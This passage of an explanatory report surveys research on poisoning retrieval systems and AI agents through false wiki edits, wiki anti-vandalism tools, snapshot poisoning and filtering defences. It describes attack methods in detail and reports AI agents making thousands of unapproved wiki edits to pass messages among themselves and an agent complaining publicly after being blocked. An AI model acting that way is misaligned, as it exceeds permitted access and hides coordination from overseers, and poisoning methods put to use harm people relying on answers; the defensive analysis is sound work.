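Plain retrieval and the recursive design were about equally accurate on clean text, but the persuasive passage succeeded more than three times as often against plain retrieval as against the recursive design. The recursive design had far more evidence, so its advantage may come from the extra true passages, the way it compares them, or both. It also took a median of 79.5 seconds per question, compared with 11.0 for the agentic system and 6.4 for plain retrieval.

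The designs rank differently in the last column. The persuasive passage succeeded against the debate design on 478 of all 921 questions, but Korn's scoring classed only 14 of that design's answers as incorrect. At least 464 of the "successes" must therefore have been replies that included the attacker's answer without committing to it. The agentic design gave 270 wrong answers and the recursive design gave 269. The attack succeeded less often against the recursive design mainly because that design seldom hedged and more often gave the right answer. A hedge is much less harmful to a user than a confident error, because a company that reads that the threshold is either 10^25 or 10^26 will probably look it up.

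Even on the clean collection, the debate design gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions. It listed several answers without choosing in 29.6% of cases and gave no useful answer in 11.7% (figures are rounded). Korn attributes this to the copies' difficulty in reaching agreement, which is unsurprising if each copy reads a single passage and many of the passages don't contain the answer. The original design performed much better, but Korn's version used a different model and had the copies read each other's full replies instead of summaries. The result is therefore weak evidence against debate in general.

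### Retrieval or persuasion

Korn also estimated how much of the persuasive passage's advantage over the plain one came from its wording. If a system retrieved both passages for the same question in separate tests, any difference in success should come from the wording. Korn attributes the rest of the gap to the persuasive passage being retrieved more often.

For the agentic system, the attack's success rate across all 921 questions rose from 11.4% with the plain passage to 45.9% with the persuasive one. Of this 34.5-point increase, wording accounted for 30.2 points and retrieval for 4.3. For the plain retrieval system, the increase was 50.2 points, with 32.2 from wording and 18.0 from retrieval. Retrieval probably mattered less for the agent because plain falsehoods seldom misled it even when it retrieved them, so retrieving more of them did little harm.

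Extra searching protected the agent well against ordinary errors, but much less against skilled writing. When the agentic system gave a wrong answer, it repeated some of the attack's characteristic phrases 63% of the time, compared with 34% for plain retrieval. In the debate design, persuasive wording gave the attack no measurable advantage. The attack's language may have been lost when the copies restated the claims in their own words, but Korn can't confirm this with only 14 wrong answers to examine.

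An attacker on a public wiki may have to use the plain version, because a volunteer checking recent changes might well notice an overtly persuasive paragraph, while an altered figure looks like maintenance. If so, the agentic system's 14.9% would be a better guide than its 43.8% to small edits on questions of this kind.

### Copies, clean sources and the subject of the collection

One possible remedy is to consult more than one source. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested 432 combinations of settings, including systems with one or two databases. They estimated that adding a second database lowered the attack success rate by 4.4 percentage points on average, and that poisoning the second one as well raised it by 6.2 points. By these estimates, poisoning both databases gives an attacker a success rate only about 1.8 points higher than poisoning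 the database in a one-database system. The choice of model made a much larger difference of 16.9 points.

However, the second database held a copy of the same material as the first, so it added true passages to compete for the two to five places in the model's input, but no new evidence. The experiment did not test an independent source, which could help more. As with circular citation, copies can be mistaken for independent confirmation, and an attacker can produce them much more easily than anyone can produce independent reports.

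The subject of the collection can also matter. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, planted pairs of texts containing harmful computer-security advice in a security forum and in a set of Wikipedia articles. An attack succeeded overall only if the system retrieved both texts for the target question and mostly did not retrieve them for harmless questions, so that they stayed hidden. On the forum, the system retrieved both texts in 38% of 50 attacks, and 6% of the attacks met both requirements. On Wikipedia, it retrieved both texts in all 25 attacks, but none of the attacks succeeded overall.

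In the Wikipedia test, every user who asked the target question would have had the poisoned texts in the model's input, although the last figure alone suggests that Wikipedia was safe. The attacks failed on Thornton's measure because the same texts turned up for over 90% of the harmless questions, where somebody might notice them. Security vocabulary is rare in an encyclopedia, so almost any question containing it brought up the planted texts. The test also used a sample of only 2,000 articles, so there were few others to retrieve.

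If the pattern holds for AI safety, a false passage would stand out in a general encyclopedia but blend in on a specialist wiki, where every page uses the same terms. The wiki would also have many more relevant true passages competing with it. A small specialist collection with only a page or two on each topic might suit an attacker better than either, because the false passage would blend in and have little competition.

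Thornton also put poisoned texts directly into the input of five models. The attack succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and in 14 of 15 with Meta's Llama 4. That gap probably isn't chance, but the gap between GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 9 of 15, could be. These texts contained dangerous advice, which developers train models to refuse. A wrong threshold or date looks harmless, so this training doesn't teach models to reject it.

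### Stronger agents in 2026

More capable agents should be better at noticing that one source contradicts the rest. Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Web*, using four invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. Because the people and events were fictional, the agents couldn't answer from memory. They could search and read for up to 100 rounds. In half the runs, the researchers placed one false article at the top of the first search results.

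OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 65.1% of the questions correctly without the false article and 18.2% with it. Its average number of tool calls barely rose, from 6.45 to 6.61, and the models' confidence stayed high when they were wrong. Among people using the same search tool, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. The human sample was small and covered only one world, but the result shows that the remaining articles were enough to find the answer. The agents had only a basic prompt, and GPT-5 got a third of the questions wrong even on clean results, so a carefully built product might do better.

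*DRNOISE* (2026) tested newer models on a set of 100 research tasks. One task asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No true document names the supplier, so the agent has to combine certificate records with delivery logs. Two separate sets of records lead to the right answer. The researchers then added one short trade-press review that named the wrong supplier.

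When a planted document gave a false answer, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from 96.3% to 26.0% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 88.7% to 1.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. In most of the new errors, the models repeated the document's false answer. GPT-5.4 did so on 80.4% of the tasks it had solved without the document.

Follow-up tests suggest that GPT-5.4 failed because it tended to stop searching as soon as it found a document that answered the question. In the run that the researchers used for comparison, it answered 12 of the 100 poisoned tasks correctly. It retrieved at least one true record in every task, but once the false review was available, its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the number of tasks in which it found a complete set of records fell from 45 to 16. When the researchers gave it all the records directly, together with the false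 document, it could usually work out the answer and got 91 right. A general instruction to verify what it read raised the score only from 12 to 28.

In Korn's test, a plain false passage misled an agent running GPT-5-mini on only 14.9% of questions, whereas an ordinary-looking review in *DRNOISE* misled the larger GPT-5.4 on about 80% of the tasks it could otherwise solve. The most likely explanation is that Korn's questions were much easier to check. A true passage stated the answer outright, and the model may also have remembered it from training. In *DRNOISE*, only the false document answered the question directly. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a true report that stated the answer, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63, and its rate of adopting the false answer fell from 84.0% in the comparison run to 35.8%.

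AI policy includes both kinds of question. Dozens of pages state the AI Act's threshold, so an agent that reads one wrong figure can easily find the right one. Whether a particular model is over the threshold is more like a *DRNOISE* task. If the developer hasn't published a figure, the agent has to calculate it from the number of parameters and training tokens. An article confidently stating that the model falls below 10^25 would let the agent skip this calculation. Similarly, the agent may have to compare several documents with different dates to determine whether a company kept a promise about safety testing, unless an article offers a ready answer.

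The apparent source of the false claim also affected how often GPT-5.4 adopted it. On tasks it could otherwise solve, the model adopted the claim 54.3% of the time when it came from a hedged, anonymous forum post, 84.0% when it came from the trade review, and 82.7% when it came from an official-looking audit report. An ordinary professional tone seems to have been enough to produce the higher rate, and an official appearance did not raise it further. A false claim in a wiki article or a page of documentation would probably also be adopted more often than one in an anonymous post.

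Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, came closer to open-ended work by testing agents that write whole research reports, including Google's Gemini Deep Research. They counted an agent as failing only if its report endorsed the false conclusion. The source's authority and the style of presentation made a substantial difference, but the document's search rank and any false documents beyond the first mattered little. The finding on rank is hard to reconcile with Shah and Ozgur's suggestion that agents rely too much on the top result. Shah and Ozgur tested only the top position, so their article might have been nearly as effective at a lower rank.

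When Zhu and colleagues used other models to check the test material, those models consistently classified it as misleading. Agents could still adopt its false conclusions during long research tasks. As with GPT-5.4, the ability to recognise a falsehood on request did not ensure that an agent would check for one unprompted.

### How far the results reach

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the questions in advance and wrote false text for those questions. A real attacker has to guess what people will ask, but needn't guess the exact words. When Zou and colleagues reworded their questions, the attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 87%. Many questions about AI policy are easy to predict, since any company training a large model will want to know about thresholds, deadlines and fines.

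The answers in these experiments were mostly short facts such as names, dates and numbers. Korn found that questions with very short answers tended to be vulnerable in all four designs, while those with longer, multi-part answers more often resisted the attack. This suggests that questions about thresholds and deadlines are likely to be vulnerable, since their answers are very short. The results are less informative about contested questions, such as whether developers should release their models' weights, because every experiment had either a right answer or a conclusion that the researchers knew to be false. None of them measured whether one planted article could bias a summary of a real disagreement.

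The researchers also used fixed collections that nobody was editing. On a live wiki, a false passage can mislead an agent only if it is still there when the agent looks, and how long such passages last varies enormously. Suppose an edit stays up for 3 days of a 30-day month, people ask about its topic equally often each day, and it misleads 40% of the agents that search while it is up. Over the month, it would mislead 4% of the agents that search, compared with 40% if it had stayed up throughout.

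A second difference favours the attacker. The researchers added false passages and left the true ones in place, whereas someone who edits a wiki can replace the true text. An agent that searches only that wiki may find nothing that contradicts the new version, so the false text hardly has to be persuasive to meet the generation condition. An editor can also delete true text without replacing it, as happened with the evaluations on AGRA's Wikipedia page, which leaves no false statement for an agent to doubt. An experiment that only adds text can't measure the harm from removing true text, so even the higher success rates could understate the risk to an agent that relies on a single source.

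The results may still apply to newer and larger models. PaLM 2 and GPT-4 are long out of date, GPT-5-mini is small, and newer models have replaced GPT-5.4. But in *DRNOISE*, models that were better at the tasks were not reliably better at resisting false answers. GPT-5.4 and MiMo v2.5 solved almost the same share of the clean tasks, yet MiMo adopted the false answer on 96.3% of those it had solved, compared with 80.4% for GPT-5.4. DeepSeek V4 Flash did better than either on clean tasks but was the worst of the three under attack. Recent progress against injected instructions may not carry over to false figures, which contain no instruction for the model to ignore.

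Most of these systems also ran without the added defences that many commercial products have, so the success rates shouldn't be read as forecasts for any particular product. The comparisons within each experiment are more reliable because the researchers changed one thing at a time. In *DRNOISE*, a plainly stated true answer raised GPT-5.4's score by 51 points, while a general instruction to verify raised it by 16. This gives people who maintain a reference source a practical reason to state important facts outright, with the evidence beside them, instead of leaving agents to work them out from scattered records.

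## How wikis detect manipulation, and what a revert does not reach

How long a false passage can mislead AI agents depends largely on how soon somebody notices it. Wikipedia locks some pages, uses a program to score edits, relies on volunteers to check recent changes, and investigates accounts suspected of making bad edits. These defences catch most vandalism quickly, but a careful edit can get past all of them. Even a quick revert fixes only the live page, and copies made before the revert still contain the false text.

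### Locks and reviews

Administrators can protect a page by restricting who may edit it. The mildest form blocks edits from unregistered visitors and brand-new accounts, while stricter forms allow only experienced editors or administrators to edit. Protection works even if nobody can recognise a bad edit, but it also shuts out honest newcomers, so administrators mostly reserve it for pages that have already had trouble. AGRA's page was unlikely to be protected because hardly anyone had noticed the trouble there.

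Some Wikipedia editions let people edit freely but hold changes for review before the public sees them. In January 2009, contributors falsely reported that US senators Ted Kennedy and Robert Byrd had died. According to Index on Censorship (2009), this led Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales to propose "flagged revisions", under which certain edits would appear only after trusted editors had cleared them. The German edition had used the system since May 2008. Such a review also protects an agent that reads the public version of a page. But correct updates have to wait too, and the protection depends on the reviewers. On the Russian edition, an editor suspected a group of accounts of helping each other's changes through review.

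### What the scoring models catch

Most edits go live at once, and there are far too many for volunteers to read. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 16 pages are edited per second. Software therefore scores edits by how likely they are to be damaging, so that the volunteers who check recent changes, called patrollers, can start with the most suspicious. On English Wikipedia, a bot also reverts the most blatant vandalism without human review.

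Trokhymovych and colleagues, some of whom worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, built a scoring model to improve on the existing one, ORES. They trained it on edits in 47 languages from the first half of 2022 and tested it on about a million edits from the following week. The model uses the text that an edit adds, changes or removes, along with facts about the edit and its author, to estimate the probability that somebody will revert it. When the researchers set both systems to catch 75% of the edits that were later reverted, 28% of the edits the new model flagged were ones that had been reverted, compared with 22% for ORES.

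Editors reverted about 7% of the test edits, or 700 in every 10,000. At the setting above, the new model would flag about 1,875 of those 10,000 edits, including 525 of the 700 that were reverted and about 1,350 that were not. This is a false positive rate of about 14.5%. Patrollers can work with that because they only need a list to start from. But an agent that rejected every flagged edit would lose about one good edit in seven and still accept a quarter of the bad ones.

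These error rates are also flawed because the model learned from reverts, so a "bad" edit here means one that somebody undid. The deletion of the evaluations from AGRA's page stood for about five years, so in data like this it would have counted as a good edit, and a flag on it as a false alarm. A model trained this way learns to imitate the patrollers, including what they overlook, and the published figures can't be used to measure how many bad edits both miss.

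The model's strongest signal was whether the editor was anonymous. This is a reasonable clue, since editors reverted 28% of anonymous edits in the training data and only 8% of edits overall. ORES relied on it too heavily. It flagged anonymous edits at 20 times the rate of registered users' edits, although editors reverted them at only about 8 times the rate. The new model lowered the flagging ratio to 9.5. But anonymity doesn't help much in detecting a paid editor with an established account.

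Deletions were also the hardest changes to judge from their text. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad edit above a randomly chosen good one (50% is guessing and 100% is perfect). The part of the system that looked only at added text scored 74%, while the part that looked only at removed text scored 66%. This makes sense, because the deleted words were often good and the harm came from removing them.

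*Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) applies the same approach to Wikidata, a database of facts that Wikipedia draws on and programs can query directly. The paper warns against relying too much on automated detection, and acknowledges that publishing the code and data could help people design edits that escape it. But if they were kept secret, volunteers couldn't check the model for bias.

### How long planted errors lasted

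In an early test of Wikipedia's volunteer editors, the professor Alexander Halavais added subtle errors to the site, such as a false claim that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years. He expected the errors to last for some time, but volunteers removed all of them within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006).

That result may overstate how well editors catch errors. An editor who spots one error can check the same account's other changes, and may then correct the whole batch. The philosopher P.D. Magnus tried to avoid this effect in a late 2007 test, published as *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2008). He added small false statements to articles about philosophers. The Scholarly Kitchen (2008) reports that volunteers corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours. The median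 correction took 2 hours and 15 minutes, and about twice as long on less prominent articles.

The median covers only the errors that somebody caught. At least half of all the errors were still there after two days, although editors had marked some of these as needing a citation. Magnus's *Fibs in Wikipedia* lists the individual results. One of the remaining errors was a claim that Bertrand Russell had published a volume of poetry under a pseudonym. The claim sounds plausible, and a patroller would have had to look it up to know it was false.

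*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (Magnus, 2023) repeated the test and found "surprisingly similar results". The original study was small, and Magnus calls its methods crude, but fifteen years of better software do not seem to have made much difference to this kind of error.

### Hoaxes that survive the first day

The largest study of survival times, *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016), examined 21,218 articles about things that don't exist, all of which editors of English Wikipedia had found and deleted. Trusted volunteers check new articles, and they reached 80% of them within an hour and 95% within a day. Editors flagged 92% of the hoaxes within a day of this check, 94% within a week and 96% within a month, while about 1% lasted more than a year.

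Over nine-tenths of the hoaxes that editors ever found were caught on their first day. A hoax that survived that day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. Because most of the checking happens early, a month-old article isn't much safer for an agent to trust than a two-day-old one.

Ordinary readers are poor at spotting hoaxes that the volunteers miss. Kumar and colleagues showed people a hoax beside a genuine article and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web. They were right 66% of the time, while the researchers' software was right 86%. People tended to trust articles that were well formatted. The software also used the creator's editing history and how often other articles had mentioned the subject before the article existed.

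These figures can't simply be applied to small edits. Kumar and colleagues left out false statements in genuine articles because Wikipedia has no label for finding them. On the English edition, each new article waits in a queue until somebody marks it as checked, but edits to existing articles have no comparable queue. Magnus's test is much smaller but closer to the risk for an agent that looks up a threshold or a deadline.

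### Why a fluent, one-sided edit gets through

When an edit has passed the other checks, volunteers can still expose the account behind it by comparing its habits, subjects and wording with those of other accounts. A small number of volunteers can also see technical records such as network addresses. An investigation can uncover hundreds of edits at once, but it starts only when somebody becomes suspicious, and it can be slow. The Portland network's edits survived for years, even after volunteers began investigating the accounts.

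The deletion from AGRA's page showed few of the signs these defences detect. It came from a named account, so it lacked the strongest warning sign, and it added no insults for software to recognise or false sentence for a patroller to check. To catch it, someone would have had to know what independent researchers had said about AGRA and notice that it was missing. Tools built for vandalism detect signs of carelessness or malice, which a professional's one-sided edit may not show.

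People with that knowledge are most likely to be watching when a subject is in the news. *Editorial governance under pressure* examined US politicians' pages during the 2024 presidential election and found that the number of edits and the predicted risk of reverts rose significantly around major political events. Articles about AI laws may follow a similar pattern, with campaigners and lobbyists reading them closely while a legislature debates the law, but far fewer people checking them two years later, when a company may look up the details.

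### Using language models to find contradictions

Patrollers usually compare an edit with the previous version of the same page. A language model can compare it with the rest of the encyclopedia, which no volunteer has time to do. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called CLAIRE, built for this purpose. CLAIRE takes a single fact, searches Wikipedia for related passages, looks up unfamiliar terms, checks whether two similar names refer to the same thing, and scores how likely it is that something contradicts the fact.

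The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts from a November 2024 snapshot of English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these conflicted with something else in the encyclopedia. Those 23 are 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence. The true rate could be higher, since CLAIRE may have missed some conflicts. In a separate trial, eight experienced editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines, chatbots or any other tools they chose.

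About half of CLAIRE's flags were right, which is good enough for a tool that refers its findings to a person. Its AUC was 75.1% on a harder test set of 478 facts, in which the researchers deliberately included many contradictions. Some of its mistakes came from treating rounded numbers, or figures from different years, as conflicts. These results used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a current model might well do better.

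This would be a good tool for a specialist AI safety wiki. At the same rates, a wiki with 10,000 facts would produce about 630 flags, about 330 of them for real problems. Its maintainers wouldn't need to work out which were attacks, because an altered date would need the same correction as an ordinary mistake. It would also look like one, since more than half of the contradictions in the researchers' collection were numerical and 23% of the total were off by exactly one. CLAIRE might also have caught the August 2026 version of AGRA's page, which gives the deadline as both 2020 and 2021.

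The method works only if the true statement survives somewhere else. A small wiki may state each fact only once, so a false replacement would contradict nothing. A deletion doesn't create a contradiction either. Slant is even harder to detect, because a tool would have to recognise that two opinions both belong in the article and that one of them is missing. CLAIRE sometimes mistook a difference of opinion for a factual conflict.

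### The ban on text written by models

English Wikipedia accepts some automated help, but on 20 March 2026 it adopted a policy that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. A tool like CLAIRE does neither, because it only points out problems for people to fix.

The ban lets volunteers remove model-written text without proving each statement false. This matters because checking a fluent paragraph that a model wrote in seconds can take an hour. But someone who secretly breaks the ban may not get caught, as with the rule that paid editors must disclose their clients. The ban will probably reduce careless contributions more than deliberate manipulation.

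Volunteers also blocked TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that had edited at scale and run bot scripts without approval. The agent then complained on a blog about its treatment. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, called the ban an overreaction. According to Gizmodo, he admitted that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. The Longterm Wiki couldn't adopt a similar ban, because models write all of it.

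### A watched wiki and a neglected one

Detecting manipulation on a wiki depends heavily on who is watching, as AI agents unintentionally showed in 2026. DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit, had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Over roughly two months that spring, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits, which Fortune (2026) reports they used to exchange messages with each other. That is about 250 a day, or about as many every two hours as the wiki had received in those ten years.

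Independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective traced the activity. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which is weak evidence because anyone can choose a name. About 98.5% of the agent edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which is stronger evidence because OpenAI often uses Azure, although many other customers do too. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that OpenAI disputes that this was hacking and says it can't respond meaningfully to a report it has not reviewed.

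DseWiki still had active moderators, who began deleting the pages in June. But the public didn't learn of the episode until September, even though the change was about as conspicuous as any a wiki could undergo. A single altered number would have been far less likely to attract attention. Fortune (2026) also describes a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, which agents edited nearly 30 times between May and July.

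After reading such reports, the Wikimedia Foundation investigated its own sites, concentrating on agents operated by OpenAI, and announced the results on 5 October. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes its statement that the agents' edits "were not published to pages with visibility to general readers". Almost all were tests. Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, adds that some edits changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently to misuse it. The Foundation found no evidence that agents had compromised its data or used its sites to coordinate.

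This is reassuring about Wikipedia's articles, but it didn't test the patrollers, because the agents were not trying to change what readers see. The Foundation discovered the activity in little-read parts of the site only after outsiders had reported similar behaviour elsewhere. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, notes that Wikipedia allows bots if their operators disclose them and the community approves, and that nobody had followed those rules here. Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, was concerned about "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". The Foundation has security staff to do this work, but a wiki that one person runs in the evenings does not.

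A small AI safety wiki can make up for some of this with simple rules. If it normally gets a few edits a week, the software could lock editing after fifty edits in a day until a maintainer has checked them. That would probably have stopped the flood on DseWiki early. The limit wouldn't stop a single false figure, so a wiki that nobody has time to watch is safer if a maintainer approves each change before it appears.

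### Copies that a revert does not reach

A revert changes the current version of one page on one site. Systems that already collected the false text don't have to check whether the page has changed. A search engine may keep the false text until it next visits the page. A company that copied the page into its RAG collection will keep retrieving the false passage until someone updates the collection. A model trained on the false text keeps whatever it learned from it.

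Sometimes a false claim is copied into print. Kumar and colleagues mention "Jar'Edo Wens", an invented Aboriginal god whose Wikipedia article stayed up until March 2015. By then, at least one nonfiction book had listed him as real. Deleting the article did not correct the book, so an agent that checked the claim in a library would still have found apparent confirmation.

Wikipedia regularly publishes snapshots of its full text, which developers have long used to train models. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that if a snapshot captures a malicious edit, the edit stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer reverts it on the live page minutes later. The next snapshot will contain the repaired text, but anyone who keeps using the earlier one will still have the malicious edit.

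Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles into a snapshot. The median for the other language editions they studied was 8.2%. They calculated this from edit records, without editing Wikipedia. The estimate assumes that no other defence gets in the way, and they acknowledge that limits on rapid editing and blocks on accounts would probably keep a real attacker well below it. But an attacker who cares about one question needs to alter far fewer articles, so the possibility of getting any malicious edit into a snapshot matters more than the percentage.

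The estimate describes Wikipedia as it was in 2021 and 2022. Carlini and colleagues notified Wikipedia of the weakness and recommended a delay before text enters a snapshot, so that trusted moderators could revert malicious edits first. They knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. Since then, researchers have accused the Pravda network of trying to get propaganda into training data, though by publishing in bulk on its own sites. Many agents also now read live Wikipedia pages while answering a question, and after a revert they get the corrected text the next time they fetch the page.

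Even a live service can return old data. Wikimedia says OpenAI's agents made hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata's knowledge endpoint, and that their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May 2026. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that half of outside queries timed out during the outage and that six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. A program that queried one of those servers in the evening might have missed a correction made that morning.

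Old snapshots can also distort accuracy tests. Semnani and colleagues found that about 4.0% of the answers in AmbigQA, a set of questions with answers taken from Wikipedia, conflicted with something else in the same snapshot. If the stored answer is the wrong one, an agent that gives the right one will lose marks.

### What exposure time does to the risk

The effect of a quick revert can be estimated with a simple formula:

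chance of a wrong answer = share of the year the false text is readable × attack success rate

In Korn's experiment, a persuasive false passage succeeded 81.9% of the time against plain retrieval. If an equally effective passage stayed on a live page for three days, and people asked about its subject equally often throughout the year, a randomly timed question would have a 3/365 × 81.9%, or about 0.7%, chance of getting the wrong answer. If the passage stayed up all year, the chance would be 81.9%. For a system that reads a snapshot, the chance depends on how long the system keeps that copy.

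| What the system reads | Days with the false text | Chance of a wrong answer over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Live page, repaired after three days | 3 | 0.7% |
| Snapshot taken during those three days, replaced after 30 days | 30 | 6.7% |
| Snapshot taken during those three days, never refreshed | 365 | 81.9% |

A volunteer did the same work in all three cases. In the last one, the risk continues for years after the page's public history shows the problem as solved.

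A snapshot taken on a random day has a 3 in 365 chance, or about 0.8%, of including the false text. If a thousand companies each copied the page on a randomly chosen day and never refreshed the copy, about eight would have the false version. Customers of those eight would get the wrong answer most of the time, and asking again next month wouldn't help, although the average risk of a wrong answer across all thousand companies would still be 0.7%. If all thousand downloaded the same shared snapshot, either all of them would have the false text or none would.

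The 81.9% is close to a worst case because it comes from a persuasive passage and a system that searches only once. Korn measured 14.9% for a plain false statement against an agent that could search repeatedly. At that rate, three days of exposure would give about 0.1%, and a snapshot that is never refreshed would give 14.9%. The assumption that questions arrive evenly is also unrealistic. If a fifth of the year's questions came during the three days, perhaps because a legal deadline was approaching, the first row of the table would rise from 0.7% to about 16%. This is a good reason to protect a page before a date when many people will need it.

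People who maintain a collection can reduce the risk by refreshing it often and waiting a little before they accept new text. In Kumar and colleagues' data, waiting one day after the first check would have excluded 92% of the hoaxes that editors eventually found, and waiting a week would have excluded 94%. The extra two percentage points are hardly worth six more days of out-of-date information. A two-day delay would have excluded between a third and a half of small errors like those in Magnus's test, but no practical delay would have kept out the edits to AGRA's page.

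## Filtering poisoned passages before the model answers

A system that copied a false passage before a volunteer reverted it can still avoid repeating the falsehood. Software can check passages after retrieval and drop suspicious ones, or limit how much any one passage can affect the answer. Each defence depends on an assumption about how false passages differ from true ones, and most of these assumptions fail when false passages outnumber true ones.

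### Odd wording

The simplest filters look for text that reads unnaturally. They often measure perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the words of a passage hard to predict, and drop any passage above a cutoff. This can catch nonsense or text stuffed with search terms, but it works only if the poisoned text is badly written. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustRAG* that the perplexity of clean and false passages overlapped considerably, so a cutoff low enough to catch most of the false ones would also remove many true ones. A perplexity filter would almost certainly miss an edit that changes 10^25 to 10^26, because the sentence still reads as naturally as before.

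### Passages that agree too closely

Zhou and colleagues propose TrustRAG, a defence that compares the retrieved passages with each other. It turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts passages with similar meanings close together, and sorts the passages into two groups. If the passages in one group are unusually close together, TrustRAG discards that group. The reasoning is that an attacker who generates several false passages for one question will produce texts that resemble each other. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) describes a filter based on the same idea.

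A lone false passage has no other false passages to cluster with, so it may be grouped with true ones. To avoid throwing out those true passages, TrustRAG also measures how many words the passages in a group share. It then has the language model write down what it already knows about the question, compare this with the remaining passages, set aside whatever conflicts, and answer from the source it judges more reliable.

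Zhou and colleagues tested this defence with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions that people typed into a search engine. The system retrieved five passages for each question. When one of the five was false, clustering alone left the attack success rate at 50%, and adding the comparison with the model's own knowledge lowered it to 9%. When all five were false, the full defence kept the rate to 2%, and the system answered 83% of the questions correctly.

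Those right answers can't have come from the passages, so they must have come from the model's training. The model got 70% right without looking anything up.

Clustering also seems a poor fit for legal text. Five accurate copies of Article 51 of the EU AI Act would have nearly identical wording, so they would form the kind of tight group that the filter flags as suspicious. A copy with the wrong exponent in the compute threshold would fall in the same group.

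### One passage at a time

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG that works like a vote. The model answers the question separately from each passage, or responds "I don't know", so a false passage can corrupt only the answer based on it. If the question has fixed options, the system picks the most common answer. Suppose it retrieves ten passages, one of them false, and the nine true ones give five votes to option A, three to B and one to C. If the false passage adds a vote for B, A still wins. In general, false passages can't change the winner if its lead among the true passages is larger than the number of false passages.

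Free-text answers are harder to count because differently worded answers, such as "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest", can mean the same thing. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and drops those with low counts. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

This design lets Xiang and colleagues prove that some answers are safe whatever the false passage says. With one false passage among ten, they could prove this for about 70% of multiple-choice questions and for 26% to 38% of questions with short free-text answers. These figures are guaranteed minimums. In the attacks they tried, the model gave the attacker's answer at most 15% of the time.

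The proof requires the useful true passages to outnumber the false ones, and the guaranteed share falls to zero when five of the ten are false. The limit is often lower in practice. In the CorruptRAG experiments, usually no more than two of the top five passages supported the correct answer, so two false ones would often tie the vote.

Answering from each passage separately also doesn't suit questions that need several documents, a limitation Xiang and colleagues leave to future work. One example is estimating a model's training computation when one passage gives the number of parameters and another the number of training tokens.

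### Limits on what a passage can influence

When a model reads several passages together, its attention mechanism lets each word draw on the words before it, so a false passage can affect how the model interprets a true one that follows. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, block attention between passages while letting the question and the answer draw on all of them. With one false passage among five, this cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 41% to 17%. With two, the rate fell only from 52% to 39%. The method stops a false passage from distorting the others, but it doesn't identify which passages are false.

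It also requires control over the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't make the change itself. Accuracy on clean passages dropped too, although a short round of extra training restored it.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, go further and keep the retrieved text away from the model that writes the answer. The principle resembles the two-model design against injected instructions. An extractor reads the passages and reduces them to single factual claims. An auditor, which never sees the original text, gives each claim a risk score:

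R = I × (1 − S)

Here I is how much the answer would change without the claim, and S is the share of other documents' claims about the same subject that agree with it. The auditor rejects any claim that scores above 0.65. A claim with I = 0.9 and no support scores 0.9 and fails. If half of the related claims agree with it, the same claim scores 0.45 and passes. A third component then decides whether the surviving claims are enough to answer the question, and the writer works only from those claims.

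Across five sets of questions, this defence held the average attack success rate to 2.1%, compared with 27.5% for an undefended system. On one set, however, the rate was 2.0% in one sample and 26.5% in another. When nothing was poisoned, the defended system answered only 60% of questions. It was usually right when it did answer, so it answered about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for the undefended system. The undefended system answered nearly all the rest incorrectly, while the defended one mostly declined to answer. For a company checking whether it must notify the European Commission, no answer is much better than a wrong one.

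The auditor treats agreement between sources as evidence, so it offers little protection when several false sources support each other. Most such attacks got through, and Yu and colleagues conclude that in these cases the system needs evidence from outside the collection.

### Seven defences against thirteen attacks

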